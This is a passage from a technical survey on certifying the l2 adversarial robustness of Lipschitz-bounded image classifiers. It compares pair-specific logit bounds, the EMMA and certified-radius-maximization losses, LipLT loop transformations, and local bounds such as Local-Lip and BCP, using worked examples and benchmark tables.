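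LipConvnet-40 is the exception on both datasets, with the smallest gain on CIFAR-100 and the largest on CIFAR-10. Very deep networks of this type are hard to train, which may hide or exaggerate the effect of the last layer. When Singla and colleagues also replaced the MinMax activation with a version with learnable parameters, the certified accuracy of LipConvnet-40 on CIFAR-100 rose from 29.71% to 32.79%, close to that of the shallower networks.

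### A tighter formula or a better network

The gain in the table comes from training without the constraint, which produced different networks. The baseline networks have orthonormal rows, so the row differences and the √2 rule give them identical radii, and switching formulas on those networks would not certify any more images.

The gain in clean accuracy (the share of unperturbed images a network classifies correctly) supports this, because clean accuracy does not depend on any certificate. LipConvnet-15 with orthonormal rows certified 67% of the CIFAR-100 images it classified correctly. If that figure had stayed at 67%, the higher clean accuracy would have raised certified accuracy by 3.2 points. The other 1.5 points come from that figure rising to 70%.

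The new formula was still necessary. For rows of length 1, ‖W‖ is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the rows are orthonormal. Under the √2 rule, any departure from orthonormal rows would therefore have increased the denominator for every pair of classes. With row differences, the denominator increases only for pairs whose rows have moved farther apart.

On a fixed network whose last-layer rows are not orthonormal, the formula alone can bring a gain. This gain can be measured without training, by computing the radii under both rules from the same logits and counting the test images that pass at ε under each. The certificates of Tsuzuku and colleagues already include this gain, so it cannot be added to their results.

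This approach requires a linear last layer. Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l_2 robustness*, replaced that layer with a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer, which left no pair of rows to subtract. They instead used a certificate based on the small network's curvature to find how far the features can move without changing the prediction. Because the backbone is 1-Lipschitz, the same distance is valid for the input. Together with a new pooling layer, this raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 39.27%, a gain of 4.75 points over earlier results that included last layer normalization. However, the certificate is more complicated, and the small network needs an additional form of adversarial training.

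### Training against all rivals at once

Hu and colleagues use row differences in both the certificate and the training loss. Their networks have last layer normalization, and they compute the extra GloRo logit as the largest value of f_i(x) + ε·L_yi over all rival classes i, where L_yi = L_b·‖w_y − w_i‖.

They found that this loss becomes inefficient with many classes. The extra logit depends on one rival class at a time, so a training step pushes away only one boundary, and another class may then become the closest. During the first 100 passes through the training data, more than 30% of Tiny-ImageNet images had a different runner-up class from one pass to the next, compared with about 10% of CIFAR-10 images.

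Their alternative, the EMMA loss (short for Efficient Margin Maximization), raises the logits of all rivals at once:

loss = −log [ exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_i exp(f_i(x) + ε_i·L_yi) ].

Here y is the true class, and the sum runs over all classes, with L_yy = 0. The radius that the network currently certifies against class i alone is r_i = (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / L_yi. The allowance ε_i is r_i clipped to the interval [0, ε], where ε is the training radius.

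Substituting these values shows what the loss does to each rival:

- If class i has a higher logit than the true class, its logit stays as it is, and the loss treats it like ordinary cross-entropy.
- If the true class leads but the radius is still below ε, the raised logit is f_i + r_i·L_yi, which equals f_y. The loss treats the two classes as tied.
- If the radius has reached ε, the raised logit is f_i + ε·L_yi, which is at most f_y.

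In the three-class example, with class 1 as the true class and ε = 0.5, the radius against class 2 is 0.66, so class 2's logit rises from −0.12 to 0.20. The radius against class 3 is only 0.30, so class 3's logit rises from −0.30 to 0.30, equal to the true class's logit. GloRo would add an extra logit of 0.70, which comes entirely from class 3.

The implementation has to treat ε_i as a constant when it computes gradients. In the second case the raised logit always equals f_y, so differentiating through ε_i would cancel f_i, and the loss would no longer separate class i from class y.

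Hu and colleagues also tried adding the full ε·L_yi for every rival class from the start, which is Lipschitz-margin training with row differences in place of √2·L. The networks underfitted unless they used weaker data augmentation or a smaller ε, and they performed worse overall, though the paper gives no figures for this comparison. Hu and colleagues suggest that the fixed allowance restricts the network's capacity more. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* shows theoretically that low capacity raises the lowest margin-based loss a Lipschitz network can reach, which is consistent with this explanation.

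The main ablation compares EMMA with a GloRo loss that has separate terms for correct classification and for certification. It tests both losses on a plain convolutional network and on LiResNet, the paper's architecture, in which each block adds a convolution's output to its input. All figures are percentages, and certified accuracy is for ε = 36/255.

| Dataset | Network | Certified, GloRo | Certified, EMMA | Clean, GloRo | Clean, EMMA |
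|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 58.8 | 59.2 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 66.2 | 66.3 | 79.6 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional | 34.0 | 35.0 | 53.4 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 37.3 | 37.8 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Convolutional | 26.6 | 27.4 | 42.2 | 40.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet | 28.8 | 30.3 | 45.8 | 43.6 |

The gain in certified accuracy is at most 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and reaches 1.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet. The paper's appendix gives 30.0% instead of 30.3% for the last entry, which would reduce the Tiny-ImageNet gain to 1.2 points. On the two datasets with more classes, clean accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.6 points, but EMMA networks certify a larger share of the images they classify correctly. For LiResNet on CIFAR-100, that share rose from 65% to 70%.

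The ablation measures the effect of penalising all rival classes together and adapting the allowance to each of them. It does not measure the value of row differences, because both losses use the same class-specific bounds.

Large numbers of classes remain difficult even with EMMA. Hu and colleagues trained LiResNets for ε = 1 on subsets of ImageNet with 100 to 1,000 classes. From the smallest subset to the full set, clean and certified accuracy both dropped by about 30%, while the accuracy of a conventionally trained network dropped by about 10%. The last layer adds no slack to these certificates, so tightening them further to narrow this difference would require a tighter bound on the backbone.

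## Bounding each logit difference through the whole network

In the row-difference certificate, the pair of classes affects only the last factor, ‖w_y − w_i‖. The backbone bound L_b is computed as if every earlier layer stretched its input as much as it can. But a logit difference may depend mostly on features that the earlier layers hardly stretch. Using this to tighten the bound requires multiplying the row difference by the earlier weight matrices before taking norms, and the activations between the layers make this difficult.

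*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) introduces LipLT, a method that gets around this obstacle by splitting each activation into a linear part and a remainder. The matrices on either side of the linear part can be multiplied together, but bounding the remainder still requires a product of norms.

### The loop transformation

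For ReLU the split is

ReLU(t) = ½·t + ½·|t|.

The remainder ½·|t| has slopes of −½ and ½, so its Lipschitz constant is only ½. Control theorists call this kind of shift a loop transformation, hence the "LT" in the name.

Take a network with one hidden layer. Let W₁ be its first weight matrix and G the row difference w_y − w_i. Leaving out the biases, the logit difference is

G·ReLU(W₁x) = ½·G·W₁·x + ½·G·|W₁x|,

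where the absolute value applies to each entry. The linear term changes by at most ½·‖G·W₁‖ per unit of input, and the remainder by at most ½·‖G‖·‖W₁‖. Together they give the pair bound

L_yi = ½·(‖G·W₁‖ + ‖G‖·‖W₁‖).

Since ‖G·W₁‖ is at most ‖G‖·‖W₁‖, this is never larger than the product bound. It is also never smaller than half of it.

Suppose W₁ = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first input coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and the row difference is (0, 1). The product bound is 1 × 2 = 2. LipLT gives ½·(1 + 2) = 1.5, where 1 is the length of G·W₁ = (0, 1) and 2 is the product bound. The true constant is 1, since the logit difference depends only on the second coordinate. For a logit difference of 0.6, the certified radii are 0.3 with the product bound, 0.4 with LipLT and 0.6 with the true constant.

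Another pair in the same network might have the row difference (1, 0). The product bound is again 2, but now the LipLT bound and the true constant are also 2. LipLT gives different bounds for the two pairs, while the product bound is the same for both because their row differences have the same length.

LipLT works because ReLU never decreases. The product bound uses only the fact that the slope is at most 1 in absolute value, so it would be the same for the activation |t|. For any activation that acts on each neuron separately and has slopes between α and β, LipLT subtracts a line of slope (α + β)/2, which leaves a remainder with Lipschitz constant (β − α)/2. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that this shift is optimal for layers without skip connections. MinMax, the activation used for the best GloRo results, sorts neurons in pairs, so LipLT does not cover it.

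### The recursion for deeper networks

For a plain ReLU network with K linear layers, let m_k be a bound on how fast the output of layer k can change, before the activation. The recursion starts with m₁ = ‖W₁‖ and continues with

m_k = ½·‖W_k‖·m_{k−1} + ¼·‖W_k·W_{k−1}‖·m_{k−2} + … + 2^(−(k−1))·‖W_k·…·W₂‖·m₁ + 2^(−(k−1))·‖W_k·…·W₁‖.

With three layers, for example, m₃ = ½·‖W₃‖·m₂ + ¼·‖W₃·W₂‖·m₁ + ¼·‖W₃·W₂·W₁‖. Each of the first two terms follows the linear parts back through some number of layers until it reaches a remainder, where it must use a bound computed earlier. The last term follows the linear parts all the way to the input.

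The LipLT bound m_K is the mean of 2^(K−1) terms, one for each way to cut the chain of K layers into blocks of consecutive layers. Each term is the product of the blocks' norms, where a block's norm is the norm of the product of its matrices. The ordinary product of norms, with one layer in each block, is the largest term, so LipLT can improve on it by a factor of at most 2^(K−1).

Replacing W_K with the row difference G in the final step gives a bound on a logit difference. G then appears in every term, by itself in the first and multiplied by one or more earlier matrices in the others. m₁ to m_{K−1} are the same for all pairs of classes.

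The final step always includes the term ½·‖G‖·m_{K−1}. The row-difference certificate with LipLT as its backbone bound would use ‖G‖·m_{K−1}, which is twice as large. Bounding the logit difference through the whole network can therefore at most double the radius given by this simpler certificate. Any further gain over the product bound comes from using LipLT for the backbone.

### Average bounds on trained networks

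Fazlyab and colleagues compared the three rules on networks with 7 linear layers for MNIST, 8 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives the averages over all pairs of classes.

| Dataset | Method | L_ij | L_i + L_j | √2·L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Product | 266.08 | 1285.18 | 2759.63 |
| MNIST | LipLT | 64.10 | 212.68 | 419.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Product | 93.52 | 131.98 | 139.75 |
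| CIFAR-10 | LipLT | 11.26 | 18.30 | 23.43 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Product | 313.62 | 485.62 | 2057.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipLT | 9.46 | 14.77 | 60.37 |

With the product method, L_ij is the ordinary row-difference bound. LipLT makes this bound 4.2 times smaller on MNIST, 8.3 times on CIFAR-10 and 33 times on Tiny-ImageNet. Given the factor-of-two limit, a better backbone bound alone must account for factors of at least 2.1, 4.2 and 17, respectively.

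With LipLT, the average L_ij is smaller than √2·L by a factor of 6.5 on MNIST, 2.1 on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. With the product method, the factors are 10.4, 1.5 and 6.6. So letting the pair affect every term increased the advantage of pair bounds only on CIFAR-10.

The factor on MNIST is probably large because the last-layer rows have a large part in common. With the product method, √2·L is 2.15 times the average of L_i + L_j, and ten identical rows would give a ratio of 2.24. Subtracting the mean row would remove the common part and shrink √2·L without any pair bounds. These networks were trained with pair bounds, which don't depend on the common part, so nothing in training favoured removing it. The comparison therefore favours L_ij, and a network trained with the √2 rule would probably have a smaller L.

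### Why these ratios are not gains in radius

The CIFAR-10 averages give every pair of classes equal weight, but the certified radius for an input depends only on the rival class with the smallest quotient. The averages therefore don't show that pair bounds double the certified radius.

Suppose a network with three classes has the pair bounds L₁₂ = 1, L₁₃ = 9 and L₂₃ = 8, and √2·L = 10. The average pair bound is 6, so the ratio of averages is 10/6, or about 1.67. If an input of class 1 leads both rivals by 1, the √2 rule certifies a radius of 0.10. Pair bounds certify 1/9, about 11% more, because class 3 sets the limit. If the lead over class 3 is 20 instead, the √2 rule still certifies 0.10, but class 2 now sets the limit for the pair bounds, which certify a radius of 1, ten times as large.

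The effect on certified accuracy depends on how many inputs are near the threshold. On the MNIST network, replacing LipLT with the product method makes the average pair bound about four times larger. Fazlyab and colleagues report that LipLT gives 63.37% certified accuracy at ε = 1.58, while the product method certifies barely 1% of the inputs.

### Certified radius maximization

The networks in the table come from a training method called certified radius maximization (CRM). GloRo and Lipschitz-margin training add an allowance to the logits. CRM puts the certified radius itself into the loss. As in EMMA, let r_i be the radius against rival i alone, now with a pair bound from LipLT as its denominator. The certified radius is the smallest r_i, but a minimum passes a gradient to only one rival. CRM replaces it in the loss with a smooth version,

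soft radius = −(1/t)·log Σ_i exp(−t·r_i),

where t controls the sharpness. The soft radius is never larger than the true minimum, and with C classes it is smaller by at most log(C − 1)/t.

The loss is the usual cross-entropy minus λ times the soft radius. The second term applies only to correctly classified inputs whose certified radius is at most r₀. For CIFAR-10, Fazlyab and colleagues chose t = 5, λ = 15 and r₀ = 0.2, which is somewhat above the test radius of 0.141.

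With ten classes and t = 5, the soft radius can be up to 0.44 too small, more than twice r₀. This doesn't affect the certificate, which uses the exact minimum at test time. In training, many rivals influence each step, since a rival whose radius is 0.1 larger than the nearest one's still gets 61% as much weight. EMMA also penalises many rivals at once, but with a different formula.

The method is sensitive to λ. On CIFAR-10, λ = 5 gave a clean accuracy of 82.87% but certified no images. Certified accuracy was 64.16% with λ = 15 and 59.68% with λ = 50. The networks also needed ordinary training first, for one pass through the data on MNIST and ten on the other datasets. Without it, they ended up much less accurate or did not learn at all.

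### Comparison with GloRo

Fazlyab and colleagues report certified accuracies of 63.37% on MNIST, 64.16% on CIFAR-10 and 17.98% on Tiny-ImageNet. The best earlier result in their MNIST comparison is 55.8%, from a method that trains with local bounds. The comparison lists GloRo at 50.1%, which is the figure for a ReLU network. Leino and colleagues had already reported 62.8% for GloRo with MinMax, and 51.9% with ReLU and a different loss. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the comparison uses the MinMax results.

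The table compares the best GloRo result for each activation with CRM's. All figures are certified accuracies in per cent, at ε = 1.58 for MNIST and ε = 36/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | CRM, ReLU | GloRo, ReLU | GloRo, MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 63.37 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.16 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.98 | 15.6 | 22.4 |

Among ReLU networks, CRM is ahead by 11.5 points on MNIST, 13.2 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. Against GloRo with MinMax, it is 5.8 points ahead on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 points behind on Tiny-ImageNet. Its 0.6-point lead on MNIST is too small to count as a difference, because the ablation study in the CRM paper reports 61.98% for the same settings.

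The MNIST networks have the same layers apart from the activation. The CIFAR-10 networks are both called 6C2F and have the same number of layers, but they reduce the image size at different points, so the architecture may explain part of that difference. On Tiny-ImageNet, CRM also has a lower clean accuracy, 23.97% compared with 35.5% for GloRo with MinMax.

### How much the pair bounds contribute

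CRM differs from GloRo in its loss, its method of bounding the network and its use of pair bounds. An ablation on CIFAR-10 varies these parts separately. The table gives the certified accuracy (%) of networks trained with each combination.

| Rule | LipLT, soft radius | LipLT, exact minimum | Product, soft radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_ij | 64.16 | 62.62 | 54.68 |
| L_i + L_j | 56.47 | 59.27 | 50.33 |
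| √2·L | 63.19 | 61.84 | 53.81 |

Pair bounds beat the √2 rule by only 0.8 to 1.0 points in each column. LipLT beats the product method by about 9.5 points with pair bounds and 9.4 with the √2 rule, so most of the improvement comes from the tighter bound on the network. Fazlyab and colleagues used a single random seed for these runs, and increasing the number of power iterations during training from one to five changed certified accuracy by 0.9 points. Pair bounds do better in all three columns, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

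The average L_ij was less than half of √2·L, and the gain was probably smaller than this suggests because training adapts to the rule in the loss. A network trained with the √2 rule can arrange its last-layer rows so that the rule loosens the bound only slightly, for instance by making them perpendicular and equally long. A network trained with the sum rule cannot do this when there are more than two classes. This would explain why the sum rule did worst in training, although its average bound on the CRM network was smaller than √2·L.

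Something similar happens with LipLT. When Fazlyab and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with the product bound, LipLT was only slightly smaller than the product at the end, so switching to LipLT after such training would help little. Keeping the product bound small also reduced accuracy. The network classified only 62.29% of clean images correctly, compared with 74.82% for the one trained with LipLT.

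### Cost and the number of pairs

The product method needs K matrix norms, while LipLT needs one for every block of consecutive layers, or K(K + 1)/2 in total. Treating each pair as a separate network would repeat these O(K²) norms for every pair, but the blocks that exclude the last layer are the same for every pair. With 8 layers there are 28 such blocks, each of which needs power iteration. Each pair then adds 8 norms, which need no power iteration because they are norms of vectors. Multiplying G back through the layers once produces all eight.

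The number of pairs is C(C − 1)/2 for C classes:

| Classes | Pairs | Pair-specific norms with 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 450 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 199,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995,000 |

A trained network needs this computation only once, and certifying an input then takes no longer than with row differences. But during training the weights change at every step, so the bounds must be updated at every step too.

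Fazlyab and colleagues run the multiplications for many blocks in parallel on a graphics processor. On one Nvidia A100, their computation time grew linearly with the number of power iterations and, for networks of 9 to 15 layers, with depth. Without parallel hardware, the time would grow faster with depth. Even with it, the time still depends on the number of class pairs, which was the largest factor in running time on Tiny-ImageNet.

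For that dataset, they therefore used LipLT only for the backbone and multiplied the result by the row differences. The Tiny-ImageNet averages above may also include this shortcut. In the example with W₁ = diag(2, 1), the shortcut gives 2 instead of 1.5, which loses the whole gain. In general the loss is at most a factor of two, so the shortcut is a reasonable default when there are many classes. They also list two options that need less computation. One uses LipLT to compute L for the √2 rule, and the other uses it to compute the single-logit bounds for the sum rule.

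Another proposal is to draw each training batch from a limited set of classes and compute only the pairs within it. A batch with 128 of the 200 Tiny-ImageNet classes has 8,128 such pairs. But an input's nearest rival may be a class absent from the batch. Including every possible rival of those 128 classes takes 17,344 pairs, only 13% fewer than for all 200 classes.

The computation can also be reduced without loosening the bounds. The algorithm of Fazlyab and colleagues sends the difference for each pair of classes back through the network separately. Because these multiplications are linear, one can instead send back the row for each class and subtract the results afterwards. For 1,000 classes, this takes 1,000 backward passes instead of 499,500. The distances between the results must still be computed at every layer, but one can get them from a Gram matrix per layer, as with the last-layer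 rows. Memory may then become the limit, because early convolutional layers have large outputs. Subtracting nearly equal numbers can also introduce rounding errors.

### Earlier and later pair bounds

Bounds on logit differences through more than the last layer existed before LipLT. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such bounds in 2017 for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) used semidefinite programming to bound each logit difference in networks with one hidden layer, for perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm. LipLT extended the idea to deeper convolutional networks by using a looser bound than semidefinite programming gives.

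*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) develops a local version of LipLT. It replaces the common shift of ½ with a separate shift for each neuron, based on the slopes it can have near the given input. If a ReLU neuron stays active throughout that region, its slope is always 1 and its remainder is zero. The bound applies to any fixed combination of outputs, including the difference between two logits.

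Work from 2026 mostly uses simpler rules. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* gives each rival class its own constant but derives it from the layers' spectral norms. Brau and colleagues still use √2·L in the certificate for Lipschitz-bounded networks.

For many current networks this choice makes little difference. If the layers before the last are square orthogonal matrices, multiplying G by them leaves its length unchanged. Every way of cutting the chain into blocks then gives the same number, and LipLT equals the row-difference bound. The network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* relies on orthogonal layers. LipLT is more useful for ReLU networks whose layers stretch some directions much more than others.

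## Training with a local Lipschitz bound

A pair bound still has to hold for every input, and in the GloRo networks that Leino and colleagues measured, the locality gap was larger than the computation gap. The local bounds of Hein and Andriushchenko were up to eight times smaller than bounds from global constants, but they applied only to networks with one hidden layer. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a local bound for deeper networks that is looser but fast enough to recompute at every training step. They call the method Local-Lip in their results tables.

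Some neurons have the same output everywhere in a small ball around the input. These neurons cannot pass on any change within that ball, so Local-Lip can ignore the weights leading into and out of them when computing its bound.

### Interval bounds

Finding these neurons requires knowing how much each neuron's pre-activation value can change. An interval bound is a pair of lower and upper limits that provably contain this value for every input in the ball. There are two simple ways to compute one.

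One can propagate a box, meaning an interval for each entry, through the network. Suppose entry j of a layer's input stays within h_j of a midpoint m_j. The layer's outputs then have midpoints W·m + b and half-widths |W|·h, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For an activation that never decreases, such as ReLU, applying it to both ends of each interval gives the new interval. Boxes tend to grow quickly with depth, because the calculation lets every entry take its worst value at the same time.

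The alternative is to propagate a ball. If the input moves by at most r, the features entering layer k move by at most

ρ = r·‖W₁‖·…·‖W_{k−1}‖,

so a neuron with weight row w moves by at most ‖w‖·ρ from its value at x.

Both intervals are valid, so we can keep the smaller upper limit and the larger lower limit. This combination comes from box constraint propagation (BCP), which Lee, Lee and Park (2020) introduced in *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*. The formula printed in that paper swaps the maximum and minimum, so implementing it literally gives an interval that contains both originals, which is valid but looser than either. The appendix to Huang and colleagues' paper has the correct formula.

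In the first layer, the ball never gives a wider interval than the box. In later layers, the box can give a narrower one because it accounts for the values that the activations cut off, while ρ does not. An interval that is too wide can make a constant neuron appear to vary, which reduces the certified radius but does not invalidate the certificate.

### The reduced-matrix bound

A ReLU neuron whose upper limit is zero or less outputs zero throughout the ball. Take any two inputs in the ball and compare the features they produce. The features entering layer k can differ only in the entries of neurons that vary, so only those columns of W_k affect the difference. After the activation, only the varying neurons of layer k can differ, so only their rows matter. Let W̃_k be the matrix that remains after deleting all other rows and columns. ReLU does not increase distances, so the layer stretches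 the difference by at most ‖W̃_k‖, and

L_local(r) = ‖W̃₁‖·‖W̃₂‖·…·‖W̃_K‖

is a Lipschitz bound for the ball of radius r. The first matrix keeps all its columns because every input value can change, and the last keeps all its rows because it has no activation after it.

This bound never exceeds the global product of norms. Deleting columns from a matrix W is equivalent to applying W only to vectors v with zeros in those positions. Deleting rows removes terms from the sum of squares that gives the length of W·v. Neither change can increase the norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector, so ‖W̃_k‖ ≤ ‖W_k‖ in every layer, and the same inequality holds for the products.

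The proof does not guarantee any improvement. For example, the matrix diag(3, 2, 1) has spectral norm 3. Deleting its second and third rows and columns leaves the norm at 3, while deleting only the first row and column reduces it to 2. The gain depends on whether the deleted neurons carry the direction that the layer stretches most, so the number of constant neurons is a poor predictor of the gain.

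### Why always-active neurons get no special treatment

A ReLU neuron whose lower limit is above zero passes on its value unchanged, so the weight matrices on either side of such neurons can be multiplied together before taking a norm, as in LipLT. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues work out a version that also uses this and explain why they rejected it.

For a network with one hidden layer, let P_A be the matrix that keeps the entries of always-active neurons and sets the rest to zero, and let P_V do the same for neurons that vary. The bound is then

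‖W₂·P_A·W₁‖ + ‖W₂·P_V‖·‖P_V·W₁‖.

The first term can be much smaller than the product of norms, but the bound from the triangle inequality also includes the second. Suppose both weight matrices are the 2 × 2 identity, one neuron is always active and the other varies. Each term equals 1, so the sum is 2, although the product of norms is 1. The sum is too large because the two terms reach their maxima in perpendicular directions, so no single direction attains both. With two hidden layers there are four terms, and each further layer doubles the number.

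If every neuron is always active, only the first term remains and the bound is exact. One could therefore compute both bounds and keep the smaller. Local-Lip instead treats always-active neurons as varying, so its bound is still never looser than the global bound.

### Activations that can become constant

An ordinary ReLU is constant only on one side. Huang and colleagues therefore give each neuron an upper limit θ, which the network learns along with its weights:

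ReLUθ(t) = 0 if t ≤ 0, t if 0 < t < θ, and θ if t ≥ θ.

The neuron is now constant if its upper limit is at most 0 or its lower limit is at least θ. The derivation of the reduced-matrix bound still holds, because ReLUθ doesn't increase distances either.

MinMax, which the paper calls MaxMin, needs a larger change. As Brau and colleagues point out, sorting activations only permute their inputs and so preserve the norm. This helps training, but it also means that MinMax has no constant regions and the method would find nothing to delete. The clipped version outputs

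min(max(x₁, x₂), a) and max(min(x₁, x₂), b)

with learned thresholds a and b. If the larger value stays above a throughout the ball, the first output is constant, and one can delete its column from the next weight matrix. The rows of the previous matrix have to stay as long as the other output varies, since either input may affect it.

Clipping makes constant neurons possible, but the bound itself gives training little reason to produce them. Moving a neuron's interval closer to a constant region changes nothing until the whole interval is inside, so the set of deleted rows and columns provides no gradient. The sparsity loss provides one. For a neuron with lower limit l and upper limit u, it adds

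max(0, u) + λ_θ·max(0, θ − l)

to the training loss, with an overall weight. The first term pulls the upper limit down towards 0, and the second pulls the lower limit up towards θ. No neuron can satisfy both when θ is positive, so the terms compete. Huang and colleagues got better results with a small weight on the second term and set λ_θ to 0.1.

The sparsity loss contributed little to the main results. Its weight was zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, certified accuracy was 19.9% without it, 20.7% with a weight of 0.01 and 19.8% with a weight of 0.1.

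Later methods have reused or modified the idea. *SPLITZ* (2024) trains one half of a classifier with the local bound and ReLUθ, and also uses randomized smoothing, which certifies a prediction by adding noise. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, study ℓ∞ perturbations and make selected neurons linear instead of constant. Their verifier must enclose every uncertain ReLU between two straight lines, an approximation that a linear neuron doesn't need. Making a neuron linear would bring no such benefit in the reduced-matrix bound.

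### The radius that a local bound certifies

The radius of the ball caps the certificate, as in the work of Hein and Andriushchenko. If L_local(r) bounds the change in a logit difference within distance r of x, the certificate against that rival is

certified radius = min(r, margin / L_local(r)).

Any perturbation δ smaller than both terms stays inside the ball, so it reduces the margin by at most L_local(r)·‖δ‖, which is less than the margin. With several rival classes, one takes the smallest quotient before applying the cap. If L_local(r) is a Lipschitz bound for the whole logit vector, the denominator is √2·L_local(r).

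The appendix of Huang and colleagues contains a small network that shows how the cap works. It has three inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. Its weights are

W₁ = W₂ = diag(3, 2, 1) and W₃ = (1, 1, 1),

and every hidden neuron uses ReLUθ with θ = 1. To turn it into a classifier, let it predict the positive class when the output is above 0. At x = (1, −1, 0), the first layer computes (3, −2, 0), which the activation turns into (1, 0, 0). The second layer computes (3, 0, 0), which again becomes (1, 0, 0), so the output is 1. There is only one score, so the margin is 1 and the factor √2 does not apply.

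The global bound is √3 × 3 × 3 = 9√3, or about 15.6, which certifies a radius of 0.064.

For a ball of radius 0.1, the values before the first activation lie in the intervals [2.7, 3.3], [−2.2, −1.8] and [−0.1, 0.1]. The first neuron is constant at 1 and the second at 0, so only the third can vary. The same is true in the second hidden layer. The first reduced matrix is the row (0, 0, 1) and each of the others is the single number 1, so the local bound is 1.

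The box intervals affect the local bound even in this small example. They show that the second neuron in the second hidden layer has a value of exactly 0. The ball alone would allow any value in [−0.6, 0.6], so the neuron would count as varying and the local bound would be √2.

As the ball grows, more neurons start to vary:

| Ball radius r | Varying neurons, first hidden layer | Varying neurons, second hidden layer | L_local(r) | Margin / L_local(r) | Certified radius |
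|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | third | third | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2/3 | third | third | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| just above 2/3 | first, third | third | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| just above 8/9 | first, third | first, third | 12.7 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| just above 1 | all | all | 15.6 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

At r = 0.1, the cap limits the certificate. At r = 2/3, the bound is still 1, so the certified radius grows to 2/3. For larger r, the first neuron's lower limit drops below θ, the bound jumps to 3, and the certified radius falls to 1/3. Once r exceeds 1, every neuron can vary and the local bound equals the global one. The output reaches 0 at (0, −1, 0), a distance of 1 from x, so the best local certificate is two thirds of the true radius.

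Without the cap, the calculation at r = 0.1 would give a radius of 1. This happens to be the true distance, but the calculation doesn't prove it. For the input (1, −1, −1), all neurons are constant in a ball of radius 0.1, so the local bound is 0 and the quotient is infinite, even though the output reaches 0 at a distance of 1.

Since L_local(r) never decreases as r grows, one can find the best radius by bisection, increasing r when the quotient is larger than r and reducing it otherwise. A bound for a large ball also holds in every smaller ball inside it. Xu and Sivaranjani use this to certify radii smaller than the one for which they computed the bound. Measuring certified accuracy at a fixed ε takes only one bound per input, computed with r = ε, and a check that the quotient is at least ε. A different ε requires new intervals, whereas a global bound gives certified accuracy at every ε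 at once.

### Combining ball and box at the last layer

BCP, which uses local bounds, reached 51.3% on CIFAR-10 before GloRo. It keeps the global bound L_b for the backbone and uses the interval bounds at the last layer, where they can be combined with the difference between the rows for a particular pair of classes.

For perturbations of size up to ε, the features stay within ρ = ε·L_b of g(x), and they also stay inside the box given by the interval bounds. For each rival class i, BCP finds the smallest value of

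(w_y − w_i)·g + b_y − b_i

over all feature vectors g that lie in both the ball and the box. If this value is positive for every rival, the prediction cannot change within ε.

Without the box, the worst feature vector lies on the surface of the ball, in the direction opposite to w_y − w_i. The logit difference there is f_y(x) − f_i(x) − ε·L_b·‖w_y − w_i‖, so the test is the same as the row-difference certificate at ε. The box can only remove feature vectors from the ball, which can only make the test easier to pass. The test therefore uses information about both the pair of classes, through the row difference, and the input, through the box.

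BCP solves the problem with a loop. It starts at the worst point of the ball and moves every feature that lies outside the box back to the box's edge. This shortens the total displacement, so the loop then stretches the displacement of the remaining features until the point is on the surface of the ball again. It repeats these two steps until no feature lies outside the box. Lee and colleagues prove that the loop reaches the exact minimum in fewer steps than there are features.

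In the earlier three-class example, the features were (0.3, −0.6), the backbone bound was 1, and class 3 limited the row-difference certificate to a radius of 0.30. Suppose the interval bounds on the first feature for ε = 0.4 are 0.1 and 0.5. The lead over class 3 is twice the first feature, so it stays at 0.2 or more. The lead over class 2 is 0.42 and can shrink by at most 0.4 × 0.632 ≈ 0.25. Both leads stay positive, so BCP certifies the input at a radius of 0.4.

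To measure the gain, Lee and colleagues computed the largest possible loss in each logit difference, with and without the box, and averaged over all pairs of classes. The box reduced this average by 55.4% on MNIST, 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. These averages have the same weakness as the average pair bounds in the previous section, since a certificate depends only on the limiting pair. They also come from networks trained with BCP, which had learned to make the box useful.

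On CIFAR-10, BCP certified 51.3% of the test images, compared with 38.1% for Lipschitz-margin training on the same architecture. The box cannot explain all of this difference, because GloRo reached 49.3% on that architecture with ReLU and without local information. On Tiny-ImageNet, BCP reached 20.1%, while networks trained with the Lipschitz-margin loss predicted the same class for every image.

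Local-Lip can be added to BCP by replacing L_b with the product of the reduced norms, so that the ball at the last layer also depends on the input. Local-Lip can also be combined with the GloRo loss. There, Huang and colleagues construct the extra logit as GloRo does, but keep the box when they compute the worst case.

### Certified accuracy

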